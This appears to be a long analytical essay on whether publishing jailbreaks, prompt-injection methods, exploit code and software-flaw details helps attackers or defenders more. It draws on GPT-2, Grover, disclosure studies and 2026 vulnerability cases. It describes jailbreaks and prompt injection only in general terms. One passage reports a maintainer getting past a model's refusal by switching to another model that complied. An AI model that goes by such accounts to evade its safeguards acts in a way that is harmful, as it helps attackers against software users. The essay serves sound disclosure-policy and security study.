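# Publishing prompting techniques: whether open knowledge helps attackers or defenders more

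## The argument for publishing prompting methods, and how to test it

A prompt is the text a person or program gives an AI model to tell it what to do. A prompting technique is a reusable way of writing or ordering prompts that changes what the model produces. People who use these systems keep finding new techniques, mostly by trial and error, and must decide whether to publish them. The decision usually matters little, but it becomes a security question when a technique is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmful and protective purposes, or when its only purpose is to make a model do something its developer tried to prevent.

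In this debate, an attacker is someone who uses a model, or knowledge about it, to cause harm. A defender is anyone who prevents that harm, such as the company that developed the model, a security team, a software maintainer or a public authority. Those who favour open publication argue that attackers learn these methods anyway, so publishing them helps defenders catch up. Opponents answer that some methods help attackers faster than anyone can respond. Computer security specialists have debated the same question about software flaws since the 1990s, and AI researchers adopted much of their vocabulary.

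### Three kinds of published knowledge

A prompting technique can be very simple. If a user writes "Night: Noche" and then "Morning:", a language model will usually supply the Spanish word. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how a prompt can carry an implicit instruction. The survey drew on 1,565 papers and sorted 58 text-based techniques into six families. It defines a technique as a "blueprint" for structuring one prompt or a sequence of them. A reader can therefore apply a technique to tasks its inventor never considered.

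Most of what people publish about prompting is general advice on getting better results. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the manual for the Claude models, advises users to give reasons along with instructions. For example, a user who wants no ellipses should explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026) starts with a bare request to explain machine learning and improves it in two steps, first adding an everyday analogy, a word limit and a ban on jargon, then a fixed order of paragraphs. A fraudster can use this advice to write a cleaner email, but gains no more from it than a shop owner does. Some of the advice also becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut over 80% of the standing instructions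 in its coding tool for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

It is harder to decide whether to publish recipes for dual-use tasks. The standard example is the search for software flaws, which is the first step both in repairing a program and in breaking into it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using an Anthropic model to look for zero-days, which are software flaws that have no fix yet. The central prompt was little more than a request to find a vulnerability in the program. The model could also write exploits, code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues published the procedure but withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because nobody had patched them yet. They expect defenders to gain more from such models in the long run, but allow that attackers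 might gain more in the short run.

Other methods get past safeguards, which are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the system against its user or operator. Developers need to know these methods to fix the weaknesses they exploit. Red teams, who look for flaws in a system by attacking it with permission, need to know them too. But an attacker can use a published jailbreak as is, while a defender still has to build a defense against it.

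How much a jailbreak matters depends on its uplift, which is what it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If it only extracts text that any search engine would return, the uplift is close to zero.

Researchers can also choose how much to publish and when. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then telling the public after an agreed delay. A researcher can also publish the general pattern of an attack but withhold the working prompts. Failure-First's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* describes this policy at a small research project. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of AI systems that write exploits and repairs, withholds more. Its public release includes aggregate results but no private targets, exploit instructions, patches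 or raw records. Other researchers therefore cannot fully rerun the work, a limitation the study acknowledges.

### The levelling argument and its opposite

Stripped down, the case for publishing has three premises:

1. Attackers will learn the method whether or not anyone publishes it.
2. Secrecy therefore mostly handicaps defenders, who cannot prepare for an attack they have never seen.
3. Open knowledge produces fixes, because more people study the problem and whoever is responsible comes under pressure to act.

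The case against runs parallel to it:

1. Many attackers would not learn the method without the publication, or not for a long time.
2. Secrecy costs defenders little, because those who can act already know of the weakness or can hear of it privately.
3. Fixes come late, stop only some of the attacks, or do not exist.

Researchers tend to assert the claim about attackers without measuring it. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which documents a weakness in one family of models, defends publication by arguing that determined adversaries could find the threat on their own, while silence would leave practitioners unaware of it. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many adversaries would find it. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025), the security writer Daniel Miessler argues more boldly that anyone who wants to attack at scale has long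 known how to automate combining and varying attack strings, and that better models make this easier every year. Even so, he is most confident about the good attackers.

Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 makes the same distinction for software exploits in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. McKee argues that well-funded groups write their own exploits, while unskilled attackers run published code they do not understand, and that publication "undeniably" makes attacks by unskilled attackers more likely. McKee supports publication anyway. Publishing the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) is easier to justify because it collects attacks that were already public, so it mainly saves an adversary from reading several dozen papers. The premise that attackers will learn anyway therefore looks solid for skilled attackers and for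 old methods, but doubtful for unskilled attackers using new methods.

Secrecy can leave defenders unprepared. McKee points out that without exploit code, a security team cannot test whether its detection works until a real attack happens. A company that gives its customers an AI assistant without having heard of prompt injection is in the same position. The company needs to know that the attack exists and roughly how it works, but it is less clear that it needs more examples once many are public. A 2025 post in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, urges researchers to publish papers on new kinds of weakness rather than further variants of known jailbreaks.

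IBM predicts that offensive security specialists will keep their leading work private, now that published attack knowledge ends up in AI training data, and that their techniques will stay effective for longer as a result. But IBM also expects the field to become harder for newcomers to enter, and expects vendors who built their detections on public research to need private partnerships instead. Defenders without access to the private research would lose the most.

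The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies can fix these weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Susanna Cox, whose criticism of public prompt collections Miessler was answering, argues that nobody can patch prompt injection and that hardening a system against 50,000 prompts leaves a nearly endless supply of variants. Miessler concedes that no defence will be complete but replies that stopping 50% to 90% of attacks is still very valuable. Cox and Miessler disagree more about whether a partial defence counts as a fix than about the facts.

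It is also unclear how much defensive work publication leads to. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers at security venues. At AI venues the numbers are nearly level, 332 to 297, and several leading AI conferences publish more defence than attack. Paper counts are a rough proxy for defensive work, since a developer can patch a jailbreak without writing a paper and one good defence can answer many attacks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) gives more direct evidence from 54 papers on AI agents for hacking, half of which released their source code or prompts. Those papers were no more likely than the rest to take a specific countermeasure, such as reporting the flaws they found, restricting access, or giving defenders advice particular to language models. Only four of 27 did so in each group. Including generic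 security advice raises the figures to 11 among the open papers and seven among the closed ones.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that even research offering only minor improvements and no scientific novelty becomes alarming when it makes attacks cheaper or lets attackers overwhelm defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the relative advantage between attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance, and treats how to steer it towards safety as an open question.

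### GPT-2 and Grover

AI researchers first argued seriously about this in 2019, over a whole model rather than a prompt. On 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI did not expect secrecy to last, since other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk.

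A day later, the teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which argued for release and already had the comparison with software flaws in its title. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

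OpenAI then released the model in stages over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported what the company learned during the release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They sorted potential attackers into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They could not see what states were doing, but on public forums they found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no code to carry it out.

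Meanwhile, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full version of the model by August. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that anyone could. A student in Munich planned to do the same but decided against it after talking to other researchers. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the method and motivated actors could repeat it.

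OpenAI published the final release with a program for detecting GPT-2's output, which caught about 95% of it. OpenAI judged this rate too low for the detector to work on its own, and admitted that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it. By then, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the delay was unnecessary, that it helped, or that the model was too weak to be of much use to anyone.

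Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the opposite approach in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built a model, Grover, to write fake news articles so that they could study how to detect them. When Grover rewrote propaganda, human raters found the result more trustworthy than the original, scoring it 2.42 against 2.19 on a three-point scale. The researchers then trained several models to tell Grover's articles from human ones, on 5,000 Grover articles each. A version of Grover reached 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other models.

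Zellers and colleagues concluded from this that defenders would have little recourse if generators were kept private. Their data partly support this. A detector with only a few examples of the attacker's output did no better than chance, around 50%, but adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%, so access to a similar generator did help the defence. Detection also depended on relative model size, with accuracy below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector. This would put a defender with a smaller budget than the attacker at a disadvantage.

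In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for the release: the model was not yet good enough to do serious damage, a real adversary could train one like it for about $35,000, and research on defences required access to the model itself. The release was less open than this argument suggests. The team published the code and the smaller versions, but gave the largest only to research teams that applied and had their identities checked, more than 30 in all. Zellers called this vetting far from ideal and wanted norms that would discourage releasing attacks without defences. Although OpenAI and the Grover team disagreed sharply in principle, both held back their largest model for some months.

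### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Both camps had compared their case to software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether the comparison was sound. They cite Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, who first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing a model because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later published a Salesforce model and said that the dangers were real and were a reason for openness, as in information security. That reasoning works for software because knowledge of a flaw usually leads to a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the conditions under which it would work elsewhere.

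Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, which means having the knowledge even if nobody had published it. Attackers might discover the method independently, and they might share it among themselves. A researcher might add that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it at once, and they tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Defenders may also have the knowledge already. A large technology company with its own AI researchers may well have found the insight alone, in which case it gains nothing from the publication. A warning is also redundant if the danger was obvious, but it is valuable if the weakness was one of many hidden ones.

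The next factor is the ability to absorb and apply the knowledge. Attackers have to come across the publication and understand it. It may contain everything they need, or they may still need money, equipment and further expertise. Knowledge that helps one side can also help the other. For example, attackers can learn from a detector's design how to avoid it. When Grover's makers filtered its output through their own detector, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

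The other conditions concern only the defence. The first is how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication. The second is whether an effective solution exists. A weakness may be superficial enough for a small change to remove it, or it may be fundamental to the system. Sometimes defenders can at least deter an attack by detecting it, and sometimes the attack overwhelms any defence. The third condition is how hard it is to spread the solution. The operator of a website can change its code once for everybody, whereas new door locks require thousands of owners to act. Greater potential damage increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm of publishing.

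Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to apply this test to each form a publication could take (the basic insight, the detailed results, the code, the trained model, an easy-to-use tool). They also want researchers to apply it to the line of research a paper belongs to, because later work may remove the weaknesses that make a first version harmless. They leave out accidents and the general benefits of open science. A publication that fails their security test could still be worthwhile for other reasons.

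Their most useful idea for prompting is the "Goldilocks zone". People with very little skill cannot use a published method, and the most skilled would have found it anyway, so publication matters most to those in between, who can use the method but could not find it themselves. The size of this group depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, the group includes nearly everyone with the skill to use it. If the publication is a finished exploit, the group extends to people with almost no skill. A working jailbreak is close to the second case, since using it may take no more than copying a piece of text. A description of the weakness behind the jailbreak takes more skill to use, so it helps fewer attackers.

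For software, the conditions mostly favour disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with cases where defenders have few options. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Centrifuge designs help a country enrich uranium but do not help anyone build better shelters against nuclear attack. They argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive in a phone call, and people cannot simply stop recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will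 do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

That conclusion only partly fits prompting methods. A jailbreak exploits a model rather than a social habit, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, just as it could fix a flaw in a website. But the fix may not last, since the next variant may work as well as the previous one. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the developer cannot update or monitor every copy. And if general-purpose models keep getting better at producing attacks on request, as Miessler expects, more attackers will have the knowledge even if no one publishes it.

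### A small model of the trade-off

The dispute is about quantities, and simple arithmetic shows how they combine. The illustrative model below is original to this reference.

Take a group of able attackers, people who could use a method if they knew it. Let c be the share of them who know it without publication. Let s be the share of attacks stopped once the defence prompted by publication is in place, and w the share of the period before it is in place. Under secrecy, only the share c attacks, and nobody stops them. Under publication everyone attacks. A share w of the attacks comes too early for the defence and gets through. Of the remaining 1 − w, the defence stops the share s. Publication therefore prevents (1 − w)s of all possible attacks and leaves 1 − (1 − w)s. This is lower than c, and publication lowers harm, when

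(1 − w)s > 1 − c.

The right-hand side is the share of able attackers who learn the method only because someone published it, which measures the size of the Goldilocks zone.

Suppose 100 able attackers each attack once, with w = 0.25 and s = 0.6. If the method is published, 25 attacks come before the defence and all succeed. The defence stops 45 of the other 75, so 55 attacks get through. Under secrecy, only the attackers who already knew the method would have used it, and all of them would have succeeded. Publication is therefore better if 80 attackers already knew the method, worse if only 30 did, and equal to secrecy if 55 did.

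A defence's speed matters as much as its quality. If the same defence takes three quarters of the period to arrive, it stops only 15 attacks and 85 get through, which is worse than secrecy even where 80 attackers already knew the method. If no defence exists, s is zero, and publication increases harm unless every able attacker already knew the method, in which case it changes nothing.

The result rests on four assumptions: publication reaches every capable attacker, defenders would not otherwise learn the method, all attacks do equal harm, and attacks are spread evenly over the period.

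Some of these assumptions bias the model against publication. If publication reached only half of the 70 attackers who did not know the method, 65 would attack and about 36 would succeed, which is worse than the 30 under secrecy, but not by much. The result is the same if publication reaches all 70 but each newcomer does half the harm of an expert, as someone who shares McKee's view of unskilled attackers might expect. The assumption of even timing biases the model in favour of publication, because attackers who read about a method have reason to hurry. If half of the attacks come before the defence is ready, 70 succeed instead of 55.

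The assumption about defenders makes the largest difference. If a researcher can tell them privately, and they build the same defence just as fast without alerting new attackers, then only the attackers who already knew the method use it, and 55% of them succeed. That is 44 attackers if 80 knew the method, and about 17 if 30 did. In both cases, fewer succeed than under either full publication or silence. A researcher can get close to these results when a single developer runs the model and responds to reports. With an open-weight model, the people who would have to act are scattered among everyone who has downloaded a copy, and there is almost no way to warn them all without also warning attackers.

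## Software flaws and attack tools: what disclosure has done

In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw in a program normally reported it to the vendor or to CERT, a coordination centre founded at Carnegie Mellon University after a worm spread across the early internet in 1988. CERT kept reports private until the vendor had a patch, and some vendors were slow to produce one. Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the details of a flaw, opened in 1993, and this practice, known as full disclosure, grew into a movement there. Supporters argued that public embarrassment pushed vendors to fix flaws, while vendors objected that the list gave attackers flaws to exploit.

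Most of the industry now follows coordinated disclosure, a compromise that usually sets the vendor a deadline. Without one, a vendor could ignore a private report for as long as nobody else found the flaw. In October 2000 CERT began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, even if no patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, later gave vendors 90 days.

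### What the studies measured

Public disclosure makes vendors patch flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, measured how long vendors took to release patches, using records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than companies with closed code.

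Attackers also respond to publicity. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, published but unpatched flaws, and patched flaws, and found that patched flaws drew the most attacks on average. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then declined, presumably because attackers could work out the flaw from the patch. A vendor that quietly fixes a flaw therefore discloses it to anyone able to compare the old code with the new, which in 2006 took skill and patience.

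Ransbotham and Mitra studied full disclosure in two papers. For *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), they analysed security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. Attacks came earlier and hit slightly more targets after immediate disclosure, but their total volume fell slightly. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they again found earlier and wider attacks, but no change in volume. They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws came out at the same time, which matters more in 2026 than it did in 2015. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers may pick busy periods, when security teams are stretched.

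Together, the four studies favour private notice with a deadline over immediate publication or indefinite secrecy, since the notice gives the vendor a head start and the deadline keeps it under pressure to fix the flaw. However, flaws were not published or withheld at random, so the published and withheld flaws may have differed in other ways. Alerts also record attempted attacks, which may do no damage.

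None of them measured how often attackers would have found a flaw unaided, the premise both camps argue about most. Two studies from 2017 come closer. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private stock of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stock within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other software and put the rate at 15% to 20%. Both figures give the chance that at least one other person finds the flaw, so the share of able attackers who know it, c in the model above, would normally be lower. Before AI tools, then, the claim that attackers will learn of a flaw anyway was false for most individual flaws over a year, though it was more likely to hold the longer a flaw stayed open.

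In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire assesses how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. His model explains why programmers tend to favour disclosure and soldiers tend to favour secrecy. His example of a useful secret is a pit covered with leaves, which works on the first attacker but stops working once someone has fallen in and told the others. Secrecy helps defenders more when a defence stops the first attack, when attacks are few, when attackers learn little from each one and seldom talk to each other, and when defenders cannot easily change the defence afterwards. It helps much less with mass-market software, because anyone can buy a copy, attack it thousands of times at home and tell everyone else what worked, and the vendor can ship a new version. A chatbot is more like the software than the pit,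 since anyone with an account can keep trying.

### The quarrel over attack tools

A published attack tool lets people exploit a flaw without understanding it. In 2003, HD Moore released Metasploit, a free framework that let users choose an exploit and launch it. Companies use it to test their own defences, but critics have pointed out ever since that attackers can use it too. The same point was made in 2025 about public collections of attack prompts. Rapid7, which employs Douglas McKee, bought Metasploit in 2009, so his case for publishing exploit code suits the company's interests, although that does not make it wrong.

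The release of Mimikatz helped both defenders and attackers. *He Perfected a Password-Hacking Tool—Then the Russians Came Calling* (Andy Greenberg, Wired, 2017) recounts how Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, noticed that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that another program could recover. Microsoft replied that this was not a real flaw, because an attacker would already need control of the computer. Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to show that it was. Within months the tool turned up in a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued security certificates for websites, and in 2017 it helped the NotPetya malware spread through company networks around the world. Microsoft began to fix the flaw in 2013. Publication led to a fix that a private report had not, but attackers had the tool for two years before Windows had a remedy, and older machines stayed exposed for much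 longer.

Patrick Fussell, who leads the team at IBM that simulates attacks on clients, takes a middle position on such tools. He concedes that they all eventually reach people who use them without permission, and that ransomware gangs have run common remote-control frameworks written for red teams. But publication also started a useful cycle in which one person described a technique, another built the tool, and a third worked out how to detect it. Fussell thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, provided they consider their audience and how widely they publicize their work. Neither camp can show what attackers would have used if the tools had stayed private.

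### When published techniques become training data

Fussell expects AI to shift the balance toward attackers. In the past, a less experienced attacker who read about a technique still had to set up a lab, find out why the first tries failed and practise, which gave defenders time to prepare. AI companies now train models on public posts, code and conference recordings, and a model can turn these into working material for someone who has done none of that work. "The gap between knowing a technique exists and being able to execute is narrowing," Fussell writes. In the model above, this means more people fall into the Goldilocks zone and more attacks come before the defence is ready. Fussell already sees speakers describing techniques without releasing the code, and tools being shared only with vetted operators.

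A flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, showed in July 2026 how quickly attacks can follow disclosure. Securonix's *One missing array element* reports the discoverer's judgement that no researcher could have found and completed the attack in ten hours without AI. Two other teams reproduced it over the weekend of the disclosure. Working exploits then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub before most administrators had patched, because people had used AI to compare the old code with the repaired code. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, by RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, describes an interval too short for any ordinary update schedule. CanSSOC (2026), which advises Canadian universities on security, warned that several attackers had succeeded.

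This supports Fussell's diagnosis better than it supports the remedy. The people who rebuilt the WordPress exploit started from the patch, which an open-source project can't hide. Moving security researchers' blog posts into private chat rooms would have made little difference. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relays a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy's project posted a proposed security fix for discussion, and within about ten minutes strangers were probing its website for the flaw. When Claude Fable refused to help reproduce such an attack, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which complied.

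The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that models have already absorbed all the documented "bug classes", the recurring kinds of mistake that exploits depend on. If so, secrecy can protect only new techniques, and only briefly if they leave a trace in public code. Attackers also do not have to wait for a model to be trained on a new technique, because they can paste a blog post about it into a prompt. Fussell's advice to pause before publishing makes sense for a new method that no patch reveals, but for flaws in open software a pause would mainly deprive junior defenders of material to learn from.

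### PHP, August to October 2026

PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, runs on more than 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a core developer found the underlying problem in 2024 while fixing a different issue from an outside audit. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could keep half-finished data and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit this but found no way to do it. Every fix they considered broke something else, and the team worked by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".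 During that time the flaw was secret and the team had no deadline for fixing it.

The work resumed when someone produced a working attack. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which researchers use AI models to audit open-source software. As part of that programme, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to audit PHP. The sequence below draws on the Foundation's account, a timeline by the security company Wiz that Willison reproduces, and reports from people watching the attacks. These reports include Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) and *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) by GreyNoise, which runs internet sensors. All times are UTC.

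| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit. |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack. OpenAI reports the same root cause on the same day. |
| 19–24 August | Wiz finds the first flaw with the help of two AI models and a tool of its own, confirms attacks on Drupal and WordPress, and reports to PHP. |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to trigger the problem. |
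| 17 October | First attempts at exploitation, according to Arghire. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers circulate online, with a wrong severity score and no technical details. |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release and moves it forward by a day. |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake. Copies outlive the deletion. |
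| 21 October, morning | Chainguard, a software distributor, ships the fix more than six hours early. |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the repaired versions. |
| 23 October | PHP publishes an advisory on a further flaw, with a setting that blocks it but no patch yet. |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the two original flaws as exploited. |
| 28 October | GreyNoise records the first successful attack on one of its sensors. |

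The accounts disagree about how quickly PHP acted. The Foundation says the all-out effort began on 11 August, while Wiz's timeline shows PHP acknowledging Wiz's reports and starting on a coordinated fix on 21 September. Either way, 71 days passed between Calif's report and the release. PHP needed much of that time because it ships source code, which Debian, Red Hat, Docker and others then package for users. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who works on AI security at the Foundation, said the team also arranged repairs for versions PHP no longer supports. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare received advance notice so that they could block attacks on sites that had not patched. Full disclosure in August would have left defenders without this preparation.

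At least three teams found the same problem within two weeks. This is some evidence that attackers would have found it too, but the three searches were not independent, because Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme and both Calif and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol. Apart from Arghire's date of 17 October, there is no sign that attackers knew of the problem before the leak. The decoy servers described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) first received something resembling an attack at 21:57 on 20 October, about two hours after Calif's video appeared. The problem stayed mostly secret for more than two months, and if Arghire's date is right, attackers knew of it before the leak but only four days before the patch.

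The PHP embargo failed once many people had to know about it. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* traces the first leak to someone who did not know the news was restricted. Chainguard's early release helped skilled attackers more, because they could then study the repair while other PHP users waited for it. Dusch complained to Barnes that anyone can now turn a patch, or even a finished program without its source code, into an exploit much faster than before. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the plan lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

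Over the next few days, many people tried to exploit PHP, but hardly anyone succeeded. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys set up to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that attackers used the flaws against a European government agency. Dusch found that several of the exploits shown off on social media worked only against a specially modified server. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from one address. This ratio shows how much of the traffic was noise, but it is weak evidence of the danger to a real website, because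 only a sensor running vulnerable PHP could register a success.

The delay that Fussell described as lost still existed in this case. The fix was public and thousands of people had capable models, but building a reliable attack still took expertise. SC Media UK also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had a dependable exploit for ordinary servers and did not release it. That decision may partly explain the contrast with WordPress, where researchers published many exploits and attackers soon used them, though the PHP flaws were also harder to exploit. On 28 October, however, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

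Roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, according to an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that Greig cites. The scanning service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP had stopped supporting. The further flaw of 23 October stayed unpatched for longer after disclosure than the two original ones. PHP was still preparing the patch on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. However, Dusch considered this flaw minor by comparison, and the first advisory had already included the protective setting.

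### More flaws than anyone can fix

PHP had full-time developers, a foundation to pay them and two months of outside help. Most projects have none of these, and the number of reports is growing fast. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which comes to about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025 if the share was the same that year.

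Maintainers describe the same increase. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said in May that security reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, more than one a day, and that most were good. The Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. The file-copying program rclone had about 20 reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Its maintainer found something worth attention in about three quarters of them. GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a catalogue number, which used to take two or three days. Willison collected these accounts from the maintainers in later entries.

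Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. So about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be recent reports or unrecorded repairs, but the backlog would be large even if those made up half of it. In the spring, Carlini and colleagues had withheld the details of most of their findings because the flaws were still unfixed.

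The organisations that keep up are those with people to fix the flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month throughout 2025. In April 2026, with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, it fixed 423. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That seems right for Firefox, which has paid engineers and updates itself on users' machines, but less clearly so for a volunteer who maintains rclone in the evenings.

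Some maintainers have begun to question whether flaws should be kept secret until they are fixed. An embargo can delay a patch because fewer people can work on it and it can't be tested publicly. In April Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, of being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a language model had found, and to give up embargoes for such flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer defended the idea in May, arguing that if another honest researcher runs the same tool, the project gets a duplicate report, but if a criminal does, the project is attacked while the flaw is still under embargo. ROI AI (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, called public reports careless because they put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. The message came from a vendor's sales address, and Bachmeyer suspected that it was machine-written.

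Bachmeyer has the better argument about shallow flaws, the kind that several strangers report in the same week. PHP is the counterexample for deep flaws, because several well-equipped teams found the flaw and the embargo still gave defenders most of ten weeks. Duplicate reports from defenders are a warning, as Bachmeyer says, but they do not prove that attackers have found the same flaw. The volume of reports is also a reason for care. Every month in 2026 is a busy period, and if Ransbotham and Mitra's finding about busy periods still holds, full disclosure does the most harm when security teams have the most to read.

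### The NHS closes its repositories

Britain's National Health Service extended the argument for secrecy to the code itself. It had published much of its software as open source, but in spring 2026 it began closing public access to those repositories after receiving reports of flaws from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Attackers would soon have similar models, which can search a public repository for mistakes far faster than a person can.

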